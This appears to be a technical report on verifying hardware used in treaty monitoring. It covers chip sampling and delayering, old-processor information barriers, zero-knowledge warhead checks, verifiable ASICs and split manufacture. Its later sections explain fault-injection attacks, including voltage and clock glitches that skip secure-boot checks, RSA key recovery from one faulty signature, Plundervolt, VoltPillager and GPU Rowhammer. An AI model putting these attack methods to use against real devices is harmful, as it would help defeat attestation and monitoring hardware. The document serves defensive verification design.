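When an inspector needs only a few devices, a random sample is much more likely to include an altered one if the stock is small. Suppose the inspector orders 210 devices, destroys 200 chosen at random and installs the other ten. If one device is altered, there is a 95% chance that it is among those destroyed. With a stock of 10,000, the chance would be only 2%.

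These figures hold only if the laboratory recognises every altered chip it opens. If it recognises only a fraction *d* of them, *f* in the formula becomes *f* × *d*. With *d* = 0.5, the rate for replaced cells in the original test at 28 nanometres, the inspector needs 598 samples instead of 299. This correction works only if the misses are independent. An attacker who swaps the same two identical-looking cells in every altered chip will escape detection however many samples the inspector takes.

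It also matters who picks the samples and when. A manufacturer that picks them can send clean ones. If the inspector picks them at the factory, somebody can still replace the remaining devices on the way to the host. Picking at random after delivery, from the whole stock including spares, forces the attacker to decide which chips to alter without knowing which ones the laboratory will open. It also means the check can detect tampering during transport. The host should take part in the draw so that neither side can control the result.

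The inspector can also remove some devices from service months later and examine them. Finding an altered chip would cast doubt on the reports it had already signed, so the host could not assume it was safe once a device had passed the first selection.

### Working on many copies at once

An inspection that takes years is of little use if a treaty requires detecting cheating within months. Baker and colleagues propose that the laboratory speed up delayering by working on many copies of a chip in parallel and by scanning only selected parts, such as the block that holds the keys and controls secure boot.

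Baker and colleagues mention that modern chips can have up to 100 layers. A laboratory could take 100 copies of a chip, expose a different layer in each and image them all at the same time. If one layer takes 36 hours, the imaging would take a day and a half, instead of the 150 days needed to work through the layers of a single chip. The laboratory could also divide each layer among several electron beams. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that all this would be expensive, since it requires more and better equipment and destroys more chips.

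Using a different copy for each layer works well if all the chips are alike. A Trojan that the factory put in the masks would appear in every copy, so the combined images would show all of it. But if only some chips are altered, the laboratory may image the wrong layer of an altered one. Suppose 1% of the chips contain a Trojan that is visible on a single layer. If the laboratory examined every layer of 300 chips, it would have a 95% chance of examining at least one altered chip. If it imaged only one layer of each chip, and the design had 100 layers, it would see each layer only three times, and its chance of finding the Trojan would be 3%.

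The inspector should therefore use this method to check the masks and the design, and examine the critical layers of every sampled chip to find alterations made to individual chips. The bottom layer is the obvious one to examine, because it shows any added cells and most replaced ones.

Scanning only the security block saves much more time on a large chip. A one-square-millimetre block covers about 1/800 of an H100, so a microscope that takes 3.4 years to image a whole layer could image the block's part of that layer in about 37 hours.

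However, the rest of the chip may not depend on the block. Baker and colleagues note that the inspector would have to confirm that a root of trust is part of the working chip and not a decoy. A host that controls the designer could include a flawless, publicly documented security block but let the main processor start from a different piece of memory. Every transistor in the scanned area would match its layout, but the block would attest to the approved software while the processor ran something else.

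To rule this out, the laboratory has to follow the wires that leave the block and find out what releases the processor when the power comes on, where the first instructions come from, and whether any other route leads to the keys or the memory. Baker and colleagues also suggest scanning the memory that holds the first software to run, because malicious software there could misreport its own hash. Some of the wires may run across much of the chip, so the laboratory may save less time than the size of the block suggests. The approved netlist can show which wires to follow, but only if the laboratory also checks that the factory added no others.

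An inspector checking an on-chip operation counter has to look beyond the security block. If the designer may have understated the chip's speed, Baker and colleagues suggest working out from the scanned circuit how many operations the chip can perform per clock tick and measuring the clock speed separately. The circuits that perform those operations are outside that block, but the laboratory may be able to scan just one of them and count the identical copies.

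## Designing the device so that a hidden change can do little

Taking chips apart is slow, and even a good laboratory can miss a swap between two cells that look alike. So designers can also try to limit what an undetected Trojan could do. Some use a chip so simple that an extra circuit would stand out. Others have something else check the chip's outputs in case it is rigged.

Alexander Glaser of Princeton University has worked on both approaches for warhead inspections. In *Hardware Security at the Limit* (2018), he proposes either building the measuring device from 1970s electronics or keeping electronics out of the critical part of the measurement.

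### Earlier information barriers

In the early 2000s, American hosts showed Russian inspectors a green light on a radiation detector to confirm that some weapon components were real. One inspector said this proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, as Glaser recalls in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*.

The table lists the main information barriers that Kütt and Glaser reviewed, followed by the one they built. An attribute system checks agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A template system compares an object's radiation with that of a reference warhead. It works with a simpler detector and takes minutes instead of hours, but it requires storing the template, which is itself secret.

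| System | Type | Processor | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET (US, from the late 1980s) | Attribute | Intel 186 and an FPGA | Custom |
| AMS/IB (US) | Attribute | Intel 386 and 486, in five computers | DOS and Windows |
| NG-AMS (US) | Attribute | PC processor and an 8-bit microcontroller | Windows XP and custom |
| TRIS (US) | Template | 586-class PC processor | DOS and custom |
| UK-Norway Initiative (from 2007) | Attribute | 8-bit microcontroller | Custom, open source |
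| IBX (Princeton, 2015) | Template | 866 MHz processor and an FPGA | Linux |
| IBX II (Princeton, 2019) | Template | 8-bit MOS 6502 at 1 MHz | Custom, with Apple's built-in software |

Most of these projects aimed for simplicity, but their devices usually ended up with a commercial operating system, proprietary circuit diagrams or closed firmware. A host could accept such a device if it built the device itself and always kept possession of it. But the inspector might need to examine the device after the measurement, when the host would be least willing to hand it over because the device had processed secret data.

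The IBX shows how hard it is to avoid closed parts. It cost only $700, and Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser report in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* that it could recognise a weak extra radiation source within a minute. But the manufacturer of its main circuit board had not published the full design, so they regarded the board as an interim solution.

### An Apple IIe that checks warheads

For the IBX II, Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its MOS 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while Nvidia's H100 has about 19 million times as many. Others had already photographed the 6502, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors, so an evaluator can find out what every transistor is for.

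A measurement proceeds as follows:

1. A detector crystal and a light sensor turn each gamma ray into a voltage pulse, whose height depends on the ray's energy.
2. An expansion card in the computer converts the height into one of 256 channel numbers, and the program adds one to the count for that channel.
3. The program stops after 262,144 pulses. At 2,000 pulses per second, a typical rate one metre from a warhead, this takes a little over two minutes.
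4. The program looks for the peak produced by a weak thorium source around the crystal, and uses it to correct the energy scale.
5. It merges the channels into 12 broad energy bins and compares them with the template.

The comparison is a chi-squared test. If *M* is the measured count in a bin and *T* the count in the template, the program adds up the following over all 12 bins:

χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

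Dividing by *T* allows for random variation. A bin with an expected count of 10,000 typically varies by about 100, which adds 1 to the total. A difference of 500 adds 25. A genuine object should therefore score about 11 on average. The device shows "pass" if the score is below a threshold that both sides have agreed on.

Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source as the genuine object and the same source with some caesium nearby as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and a threshold of 100 clearly separated the two groups. This is a good result for a prototype, but 150 trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 2%.

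In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) applied the same test to a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball. They set the threshold at 30, which a genuine object should exceed about once in 1,000 measurements, and the ball passed all 100 times. This is evidence that false alarms are rare, but it is little evidence about false passes, which matter more to the inspector.

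The designers also moved the template from electronic memory to a punched card, which a simple and easily checked machine can read. The card holds 288 bits of template data and 208 bits of padding chosen by the host. At every inspection the device displays a hash of the whole card, so the inspector can confirm that the host has not changed the template. Without the padding, an inspector could try plausible templates on a computer until one gave the right hash. But the inspector never sees the card's contents, and so has to rely on the device to compute the hash correctly.

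### Whether an old chip can be rigged

Kütt and Glaser argue that a chip from the 1970s or early 1980s is very unlikely to contain a Trojan that would help a host today. The saboteur would have had to foresee a device that nobody had designed yet, and the Trojan would have had to go undetected for forty years.

A saboteur who built in a general-purpose backdoor, like the one from Illinois, would not have needed foresight. But that backdoor took 959 extra gates. At four transistors per gate, it would almost double the transistor count of a 6502, and the people who reconstructed the circuit would almost certainly have noticed it.

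This argument applies only to chips that really are old. A manufacturer still makes the 6502 and estimates that total production may have reached ten billion, so a host could easily obtain new ones. It could also have a lookalike made. The original chip measures 3.9 by 4.3 millimetres. At the density of the 28-nanometre chip that Puschner and colleagues examined, that area would hold more than 20 million logic cells. A forger could fit a complete imitation of the 6502 into a small part of it and use the rest for a Trojan. The published circuit would help the forger imitate the chip accurately.

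Inspectors can guard against this because the real chip uses 8-micrometre technology, and commercial X-ray instruments can resolve details of a micrometre or less. Kütt and Glaser plan to compare chips with the known circuit using X-ray microscopy, or to confirm the chips' age or origin directly. If the X-rays work, an inspector could check every unit without destroying any. Altered doping might still escape notice, but an elaborate trigger would be hard to build that way.

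The chip's simplicity is a better reason to trust it than its age, because an inspector who has checked every transistor no longer needs to know when the chip was made. A Trojan can consist of a few transistors, so even a chip this simple could contain one, but it would be very hard to hide from somebody who looked. Glaser went too far in telling Princeton Engineering that with chips this simple "it basically would be impossible to build in a backdoor".

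The rest of the computer needs the same scrutiny. Kütt and Glaser designed the two expansion cards themselves but built them with ready-made components, including a converter that turns each pulse into a number. The 6502 receives only these numbers. A Trojan in the converter could react to a certain rhythm of pulses, which the host could produce with a radioactive source, and output the pulse heights of a genuine warhead. The 6502 would then correctly calculate a pass from false data. The high-voltage supply for the light sensor is also a ready-made module. Kütt and Glaser say that replacing it with individual parts would be straightforward. Designers could probably do the same with the converter, which handles at most 20,000 pulses per second.

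Old processors are also too slow for some jobs. A 6502 could read a power meter but could not hash a data centre's traffic. Even if it processed one byte per tick of a 1 MHz clock, it would handle only a million bytes per second, while a 100-gigabit-per-second cable carries up to 12.5 billion.

### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a way to compare two warheads without recording their secrets during the inspection. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge protocol convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

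The inspector wants to know whether a test object is identical to a reference warhead. A beam of neutrons passes through each object onto an array of detectors, and the resulting pattern would normally reveal the object's design. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads every detector with the complement of the expected count.

Suppose the two sides have agreed on a total of 5,000. If 1,200 neutrons should get through the warhead to a particular detector, the host preloads it with 3,800 counts. After the measurement, every detector in the array shows about 5,000. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that this total is the maximum count, which a detector without a preload would record if nothing stood in the beam. Because every detector shows the same number, the inspector learns that the object matches the preload, but nothing about its design.

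If a fake lets 1,500 neutrons through to the same detector, the total will be 5,300. Random variation is only about 71 (the square root of 5,000), so the inspector will notice.

A dishonest host could prepare one array to match the genuine warhead and another to match the fake. To counter this, the inspector decides at the last moment which array goes with which object. The host then has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round and a 3% chance over five rounds. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth.

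The original proposal uses bubble detectors, in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so the detectors need no electronics. After a successful test they contain nothing secret, so the host can let the inspector take them away and examine them.

The 2014 results came from simulations. A team led by Sébastien Philippe has since used this method to compare real objects without revealing sensitive information about them, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

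A panel at Sandia found several practical difficulties. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the method shows only that objects are identical. If the host presented only empty containers, they would all match. The inspector must therefore have a reference warhead known to be genuine, perhaps one chosen from a deployed missile, and keep track of it between inspections.

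The host's secret is also at risk whenever something goes wrong. If an object is slightly out of position, its edges appear in the image. If the neutron source fails completely, the detectors show the preload. Small errors can add up to a leak over many inspections even when every test passes. An inspector would normally want to see the equipment reject a fake, but a rejection also reveals part of the preload.

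Marleau and colleagues suggested shuffling the detectors after the measurement, so that the inspector sees the counts but not where each was measured. They were not sure that this would stop every leak. They considered the inspector's last-minute choice valuable in its own right because it also works with other kinds of detector.

### A fast chip that has to prove its results

Unpredictable choices can also expose a chip that returns wrong results. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposes pairing a fast chip, made in an advanced factory that nobody has to trust, with a slow chip from an older, trusted factory. (An ASIC is a chip designed for a particular task.) The fast chip does the calculation and supplies a proof with every result. The slow chip checks the proof, which can take less work than repeating the calculation.

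The calculation consists of layers of additions and multiplications. The fast chip first claims a final output. The slow chip replies with random challenges, which turn the claim about the last layer into a claim about the layer before it. This repeats layer by layer until the claim is about the original input, which the slow chip can check directly.

A false answer almost always leads to a contradiction. In most steps, the fast chip sends a quadratic formula and the slow chip evaluates it at a random point. Two different quadratic formulas can agree at no more than two points, and the slow chip chooses from an enormous range of numbers. If there are *p* numbers to choose from, *d* layers with *G* operations each, and *Y* outputs, the chance of accepting a wrong result is less than

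(log₂ *Y* + 5*d* log₂ *G*) / *p*

With 20 layers of 16,384 operations each, 16,384 outputs, and *p* = 2^61 − 1, this probability is less than one in a thousand trillion. The limit holds for any Trojan in the fast chip, whatever its trigger, and the inspector doesn't have to find the Trojan.

This assurance takes a lot of resources. Wahby and colleagues used circuit designs and simulations to compare the pair of chips with a single trusted chip doing the whole calculation. They assumed 350-nanometre technology for the trusted factory and 7-nanometre technology for the other. The pair performed better only if the two technologies were more than a decade apart and the calculation involved tens of thousands of operations. For one transform used in signal processing, the pair matched the single chip at about 1,000 data points and was two to three times better for larger inputs. The slow chip used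 about 99% of the pair's energy at the largest size they tabulated. Even where the pair outperforms the single trusted chip, it needs orders of magnitude more resources than the fast chip used without proofs.

The slow chip also needs data prepared in advance for its questions. At 10,000 calculations per second, a 10-terabyte drive of this data would last about a day. Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017), in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, acknowledge that the cost comparison for these chips had ignored this preparation. In an inspection, someone would have to keep bringing encrypted drives to the host's site, and the host would want to know whether they held anything else.

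The proofs leave several other risks:

- **Leaks.** The fast chip sees the data and could transmit them by radio or through its power consumption. Wahby and colleagues simply assume that it can communicate only with the slow chip.
- **Refusal.** The fast chip can stop working, which gives the host a period without monitoring.
- **False input.** If the host feeds the device harmless data, the result and the proof will both be correct.
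- **A rigged checker.** Both sides still have to trust the slow chip.

The method takes far more computation when the calculation being proved operates on individual bits, as common hash functions such as SHA-256 largely do. The box on the data cable would therefore be a poor candidate. A slow trusted chip could instead recompute a random sample of the hashes, which would take less computation. If it checks one in 1,000, it has a 95% chance of catching a Trojan that falsifies 3,000 hashes, but it would probably miss one that falsifies only ten.

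### Chips from rival suppliers

An inspector who trusts no supplier can give the same input to chips from two suppliers that are unlikely to cooperate, and compare the answers. This needs roughly twice as much hardware, which is far less than the proofs require, and it also works for hashing.

Wahby and colleagues object that comparing the outputs of chips from different factories is worthless if the factories collude, which is a real possibility because so few can make advanced chips. They counted 13 top-end factories in five countries in 2016. Under a treaty, the host and the inspector can each supply one chip, which reduces this problem. Neither side has to trust the other's chip, because a false pass requires both chips to give the same wrong answer.

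Comparing the answers of chips from different suppliers works only if the suppliers have separate designs as well as separate factories, because two factories working from the same rigged layout will produce the same Trojan. The circuit that compares the answers could also be rigged. To avoid relying on it, each chip can sign its report with its own key, and the inspector can compare the reports at home.

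A second chip doesn't protect secrets, since either chip could leak them on its own. Either side could also cause a false alarm by making its chip give a wrong answer, so the two sides have to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch. Adding a third chip and accepting the majority answer would be risky, because two colluding suppliers could outvote the honest one.

### Letting the inspector pick the unit

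Both sides want to be the last to examine a device before it measures anything secret. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a procedure that gives each side most of what it wants:

1. The two sides design the device together, with no part that only one of them understands.
2. The host examines several identical copies and certifies them all.
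3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and at least one other to take home.
4. They seal the remaining copies together and keep them as spares.
5. They test the chosen device together and then use it.

The host has certified whichever copy the inspector picks. The inspector can take apart the copy that goes home because it has never measured anything secret.

This deters cheating but does not rule it out. Suppose the host brings ten copies, and the inspector uses one and takes another home to a laboratory that can recognise any rigged device. The host does best by rigging five, which gives it a 28% chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes home a clean one. If the inspector takes home all nine unused copies, the host's best chance falls to 10%.

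The inspector also has to make sure that nobody alters or swaps either copy after the choice. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, warn that this can be especially difficult for a large device deep inside the host's country. They recommend building the device from modules, which are cheaper to duplicate and easier to take home. The inspector can also examine a more complex module if it has enough time in its own laboratory. But modules that are too small are easy to lose track of, and so presumably easy to swap.

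### Trusted factories and split manufacture

A government can also have its chips made in a factory it controls. This protects against altered masks and changes during fabrication, but the factory will still reproduce any Trojan in the design. The factory may also have to use much older technology. Wahby and colleagues gave the example of India, whose 800-nanometre technology was 25 years behind the best available in 2016. They estimated that chip area multiplied by energy use would be about 100 million times higher with the older technology.

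In a treaty, the host may distrust a factory that the inspector trusts. The two sides could look for a neutral factory, or both could send observers to the one they use. This may be realistic for a small chip that doesn't need recent technology.

Split manufacture is meant to produce trustworthy chips with modern technology. An advanced but untrusted factory makes the transistors and the lowest wiring layers, and a trusted factory adds the upper layers. The first factory doesn't see how the parts connect, so it should have difficulty finding the right place for a Trojan. Perez and Pagliarini (2020), in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing*, report that several teams have made working chips this way, with a performance loss of about 5%. But split manufacture is not part of the normal supply chain, and it requires two factories that have compatible technologies and are willing to work together.

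An attacker can also sometimes guess the missing wires, because layout software puts connected gates close together. The attacker can start by connecting each loose end to the nearest plausible partner. This approach recovered 96% of the connections on average in circuits of up to about 3,500 gates, but similar methods recovered at most 5.5% in a circuit of 847,000 gates. Other attacks treat the missing wires as unknowns in a logic puzzle, and they recovered a circuit with the same function as the original even for a design with 94,000 gates.

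A low recovery rate is only limited reassurance, since a Trojan may need only one particular wire. In the 847,000-gate circuit, one method put the correct partner on its shortlist 82% of the time, which leaves an attacker far fewer places to try. *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017) notes that one advanced attack had defeated most of the protections proposed by then. In response, *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) proposes locking the lower part of the chip with a secret key that the trusted factory builds into the upper wiring.

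Split manufacture has a more basic problem when used for a verification device. It relies on the untrusted factory not knowing the design, and Perez and Pagliarini say that an attacker who has the netlist defeats it completely. But the host and the inspector both need to study the netlist before they can trust the device, and a host with influence over the factory can give it the netlist.

A newer variant doesn't depend on secrecy. Many large processors now consist of several smaller chips, called chiplets, mounted on a shared piece of silicon called an interposer. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a trusted factory make the interposer with 65- or 90-nanometre technology, while the chiplets can come from anyone. All messages between chiplets must pass through the interposer, where circuits check each memory request against a list of permissions. If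 the chiplet isn't allowed to access that part of memory, the circuits block the request or stop the system.

These checks reduced performance by about 4% on average in an evaluation of a 64-core processor. The older technology also makes the interposer easier to inspect. An interposer is larger than many chips, but logic cells occupy less than 3% of the one Williams and colleagues describe.

In the box on the data cable, an interposer of this kind could stop the chiplet that handles traffic from accessing the memory that holds the signing key. If the hashing chiplet hashed the wrong data but used only the memory it is allowed to access, the interposer would not detect the error.

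## Understanding how a glitch makes an honest chip err

The designs that limit what a hidden change can do all rely on at least one honest chip, such as the slow chip that checks proofs or the interposer that checks memory requests. A host with the device on its premises may be able to make even that chip err by glitching it.

### Signals that arrive too late

At each tick of the clock, a chip's storage cells capture the signals that reach them and send new signals through the gates to the next set of cells. Those signals have to arrive before the next tick and hold steady for a moment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks*, express this as an inequality. If the tick reaches every cell at the same time, it is

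*T* > *t*_out + *t*_path + *t*_setup

Here *T* is the time between ticks, *t*_out is the time a cell takes to send out its value, *t*_path is the delay along the slowest path through the gates, and *t*_setup is how long the signal must hold steady before the tick.

Suppose a chip runs at 1 GHz, so *T* is 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If the three delays are 60, 800 and 40 picoseconds, the signal takes 900 picoseconds, leaving 100 to spare.

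Gates switch more slowly at a lower voltage. By a textbook formula that Liu and colleagues reproduce, a gate whose transistors turn on at 0.3 volts takes about 22% longer to switch at 0.9 volts than at 1 volt. If all three delays grow by 22%, the signal needs 1,098 picoseconds and misses the tick. The storage cell may then keep its old value, or catch the signal halfway between 0 and 1 and settle to either value. A shorter path that normally needs 500 picoseconds would need 610 and still be in time. A moderate drop in voltage therefore causes errors only in the slowest parts of the chip.

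An early clock tick has the same effect. If a tick comes 850 picoseconds after the previous one, a signal that needs 900 is late even at full voltage. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which clock and voltage glitches produced identical faults. Overheating can also make signals late, but it is hard to time precisely.

*Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2020) explains that the number of wrong bits grows gradually with the stress on the chip. An attacker can therefore start with low stress and increase it until just a bit or a byte goes wrong, but too much stress crashes the chip.

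### Clock, voltage, pulse, laser and software

The table compares the main ways to cause a fault. The prices are estimates by Liu and colleagues, based mostly on equipment that anyone can buy.

| Method | Access needed | Precision | Equipment | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock glitch | The pin for an external clock, which some chips don't have | One chosen tick, but the whole chip | $50 to $600 | Perhaps marks on the circuit board |
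| Voltage glitch | The chip's power supply | A short moment, but the whole chip | $50 to $600 | Perhaps marks on the circuit board |
| Electromagnetic pulse | A coil held close to the chip | A short moment and one area of the chip | $4,000 to over $10,000 | Often none on the chip or board |
| Laser | The bare silicon | A short moment and as little as one bit | $500 to over $50,000 | An opened chip package |
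| Software that lowers the voltage | Full control of the operating system | Rough timing, all processor cores | None | Nothing physical |
| Software that disturbs memory | Permission to run a program | Single bits, but only in weak memory cells | None | Error counts and crashes |

*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) classifies laser attacks as semi-invasive because the attacker has to open the chip's package at least partly. The other methods in the table are non-invasive.

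The price depends heavily on the type of error. Liu and colleagues list the cheapest published method for each target. Making a simple microcontroller skip an instruction costs about $10, but flipping one chosen bit in it takes a laser costing around $100,000.

They put the success rate at 1.4% for clock and voltage glitches, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and nearly 100% for lasers. Each figure comes from a single experiment, and they also cite precisely timed clock glitches that worked every time, so the ranking is only a rough guide. A low rate gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. At 1.4% per attempt, 327 independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. If the device restarts within a second, those attempts take less than six minutes.

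### From a late signal to a wrong program

To find weak points in a device's software, an evaluator needs a fault model, which is an assumption about the errors an attacker can cause. The evaluator can then go through the program and ask what would happen if such an error hit each instruction. Most attacks on a verification device would fit one of these models:

- **Skipped instruction.** The processor carries on as if one instruction were missing from the program.
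- **Flipped bit.** A single 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse.
- **Corrupted value.** A byte or a whole number changes to something the attacker usually can't choose.

One flipped bit can change a number a great deal. Liu and colleagues mention an election in which a cosmic ray caused a voting system to count 4,096 extra votes. That number is 2^12, the amount a single bit can add when it flips from 0 to 1. A host accused of tampering with a count could also blame a cosmic ray.

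The effect of a physical fault can depend on the instruction it hits. Yuce and colleagues give the example of a bit that flips inside the processor's arithmetic circuit. During an addition, one bit of the result is wrong. If the processor is calculating a memory address, it fetches data from the wrong place, and any number of bits in that data may be wrong. An evaluator who considers only single wrong bits in the stored data would miss the second case.

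### Getting past a check

Secure boot uses complex mathematics to check a signature, but the result is a single yes or no. At the end, the processor typically compares two values, then executes a jump instruction that determines whether it runs the new software or halts. If the program is arranged so that the processor halts only when it jumps, skipping that instruction lets any software through. The attacker doesn't need the signing key, so a longer key wouldn't prevent the attack.

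A host would load its own software, switch the device on and inject the fault just as the processor reaches the jump. If the attempt fails, the host can restart the device and try again. Researchers got past the start-up check of AMD's security processor in roughly this way.

The same applies to any decision a program makes by comparing values, such as whether a password is correct or a measurement is below a limit.

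### Factoring a key with one wrong signature

Faults can also reveal a secret key. In *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (2001), Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed that a single wrong signature can be enough to break RSA, a widely used signature scheme. They first presented the attack in 1997.

An RSA public key consists of a number *N*, which is the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*, and an exponent *e*. The signer also has a secret exponent *d*. To sign a message *x*, the signer computes

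*S* = *x*^*d* mod *N*

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that *S*^*e* mod *N* gives *x* again. The key is safe only as long as nobody can find *p* and *q*, because anyone who knows them can easily calculate *d*.

Most programs calculate the signature modulo *p* and modulo *q* separately, then combine the two results. This is about four times faster than working modulo *N* directly, but it also makes the attack easy.

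Take a tiny key with *N* = 55 = 5 × 11, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and sign the message 2:

1. 2^7 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.
2. Divided by 11, it leaves a remainder of 7.
3. The only number below 55 that leaves both remainders is 18, so 18 is the signature. As a check, 18^3 is 5,832, which leaves 2 when divided by 55.

Now suppose a fault makes the half modulo 5 come out as 4 instead of 3, while the other half is correct. The only number below 55 that leaves 4 when divided by 5 and 7 when divided by 11 is 29, so the device sends out 29. The attacker, who also has the correct signature, takes the difference and finds the largest number that divides both it and *N*:

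gcd(29 − 18, 55) = gcd(11, 55) = 11

Dividing 55 by 11 gives the other prime, 5. The method works because both signatures are correct modulo 11 but disagree modulo 5, so their difference is a multiple of 11 but not of 5. The type and exact timing of the error don't matter, as long as it affects only one half of the calculation. Computers find greatest common divisors very quickly, even for numbers hundreds of digits long.

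Arjen Lenstra improved the attack so that it needs only the message and the faulty signature. In the example, 29^3 − 2 is 24,387, and gcd(24,387, 55) is again 11. If a device computes RSA signatures without splitting them into halves, Boneh and colleagues estimate that the attacker needs about 1,000 faulty signatures.

Two features of a treaty device help the attacker. First, the host normally reads every report before it leaves the site, so it has the messages and signatures it needs. It can also withhold the faulty signature, so the inspector may never see it. Second, Anderson recommends a signature scheme without random numbers to prevent hidden messages, but such a scheme lets the host obtain a correct and a faulty signature of the same message. Random padding that the host doesn't know would hinder the attack. As a simple remedy, Boneh and colleagues suggested that the device check each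 signature before releasing it.

The attack was still theoretical when they published it. They knew of no experiment that had tried it on real hardware.

### Lowering the voltage from software

Fault attacks used to require equipment next to the chip. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues caused faults in Intel processors with software alone. Modern processors adjust their own voltage to save power, and Intel's had an undocumented setting that let the operating system lower the voltage further.

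The target was SGX, a feature that runs a program in a protected area called an enclave. Even someone who controls the operating system is not supposed to be able to read or alter what happens there. SGX also encrypts and authenticates the enclave's memory, but this doesn't help if the processor calculates the wrong result before writing it to memory.

Multiplications failed at reduced voltage, but simple operations such as additions did not. Murdock and colleagues suspect that this is because signals have a longer path through a multiplier. The drop in voltage that a chip tolerated varied with temperature and between chips with the same model number, so an evaluator who tests a single chip could get a misleading result.

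They also carried out the attack on RSA in practice. At first the faults were useless, presumably because they affected both halves of the calculation. When the researchers lowered the voltage during only part of the calculation, one faulty result was enough to recover a 2,048-bit key.

Faults also threaten AES, a cipher that scrambles data in ten rounds when it uses a 128-bit key. If a fault hits one byte in the eighth round, the error spreads through the remaining rounds in a way that depends on the key. The attacker encrypts the same data twice, once with the fault and once without, and looks for keys that would produce the difference between the two results. This takes about 4.3 billion (2^32 + 256) trial encryptions on average, instead of up to 2^128. Murdock and colleagues recovered an AES key in a couple of minutes, including the time to cause the fault.

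The researchers could also corrupt attestation, but the faulty reports carried invalid authentication codes, so a recipient would have rejected them. Faults during key derivation might leak information about the processor's permanent keys, but they left that question for later work.

In another demonstration, an enclave looked up software authors in a list of approved names. A faulty multiplication sent the lookup to memory the attacker controlled, where the attacker could put any name. The attack needed a list of about 530,000 entries to work reliably, so few real programs would be vulnerable to this form of it.

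### A $30 board on the voltage line

Intel responded with updates that switch off the software setting, and attestation now shows whether it is off. Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020), in *VoltPillager*, bypassed this with a circuit board that cost about $30 to build. They connected it to the wires that carry the processor's voltage requests to a separate regulator chip. These requests carry no proof of who sent them, so the regulator also acted on those from the board.

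The attack again extracted RSA and AES keys from enclaves, including on a machine with the software setting disabled. Attestation could have correctly reported that the setting was off while someone changed the voltage through the wires.

The board also timed faults better than software could. Of 60 attempts to disturb a multiplication in a loop, 53 succeeded, and three quarters of those hit within 300 rounds of the same point, about 14,600 rounds into the loop. Chen and colleagues discovered a new type of fault, in which the processor seems to write a value to memory slightly too late. A program that increased two equal numbers and then compared them sometimes found them different, apparently because it read an old value for one of them.

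Intel told the researchers that opening the case to tamper with the hardware was "out of scope" for SGX, and it did not plan a fix. That may be reasonable for a laptop whose owner wants protection from malicious software, but for a device on the host's premises, someone opening the case is one of the main threats. An inspector should find out which attackers a manufacturer had in mind before relying on a security feature.

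### Disturbing the memory of a graphics processor

Another type of fault occurs in memory chips. Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory has to refresh it many times a second. Reading one row of cells very often makes the neighbouring rows leak faster, and if a cell loses too much charge before the next refresh, its bit flips. Researchers described this effect, called Rowhammer, in 2014. An attacker can cause it with a normal program that never writes to the affected cells.

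Graphics processors (GPUs) have their own memory, and the first successful attack on it came much later. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported eight flipped bits on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack*, a single flipped bit was enough to reduce an AI model's accuracy from 80% to 1%.

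In 2026, two teams independently took over a whole computer by flipping bits on its GPU, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Their attacks worked only when the IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a GPU can access, was switched off.

Nvidia recommended error correction as the main defence. The memory stores one extra byte of check data for every 16 bytes, which is enough to repair one wrong bit and detect two. If three bits are wrong, the circuit may try to correct the data and produce another wrong value, without any warning.

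*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) got past this defence by causing far more errors. Published attacks on the A6000 had flipped 16 bits per gigabyte in 2025 and 758 earlier in 2026. *GPUThor* flipped about 114,000 per gigabyte on the A6000, and 377,000 on the related A5000. With error correction on, it caused about one uncorrectable error per hour on the A6000, and each one crashed the GPU.

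They also took full control of the host computer with error correction on. Finding suitable memory cells took about four days, after which they could read and write any memory in less than two minutes. Even errors that the GPU detected were useful, because it kept running for about 10 milliseconds before shutting down. An attack that used those errors needed the IOMMU to be off, but one that used an undetected triple error did not.

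Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, and the attack code was due to become public on 15 November, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, passed on to its members Nvidia's advice to switch on both error correction and the IOMMU, since a driver update alone does not solve the problem.

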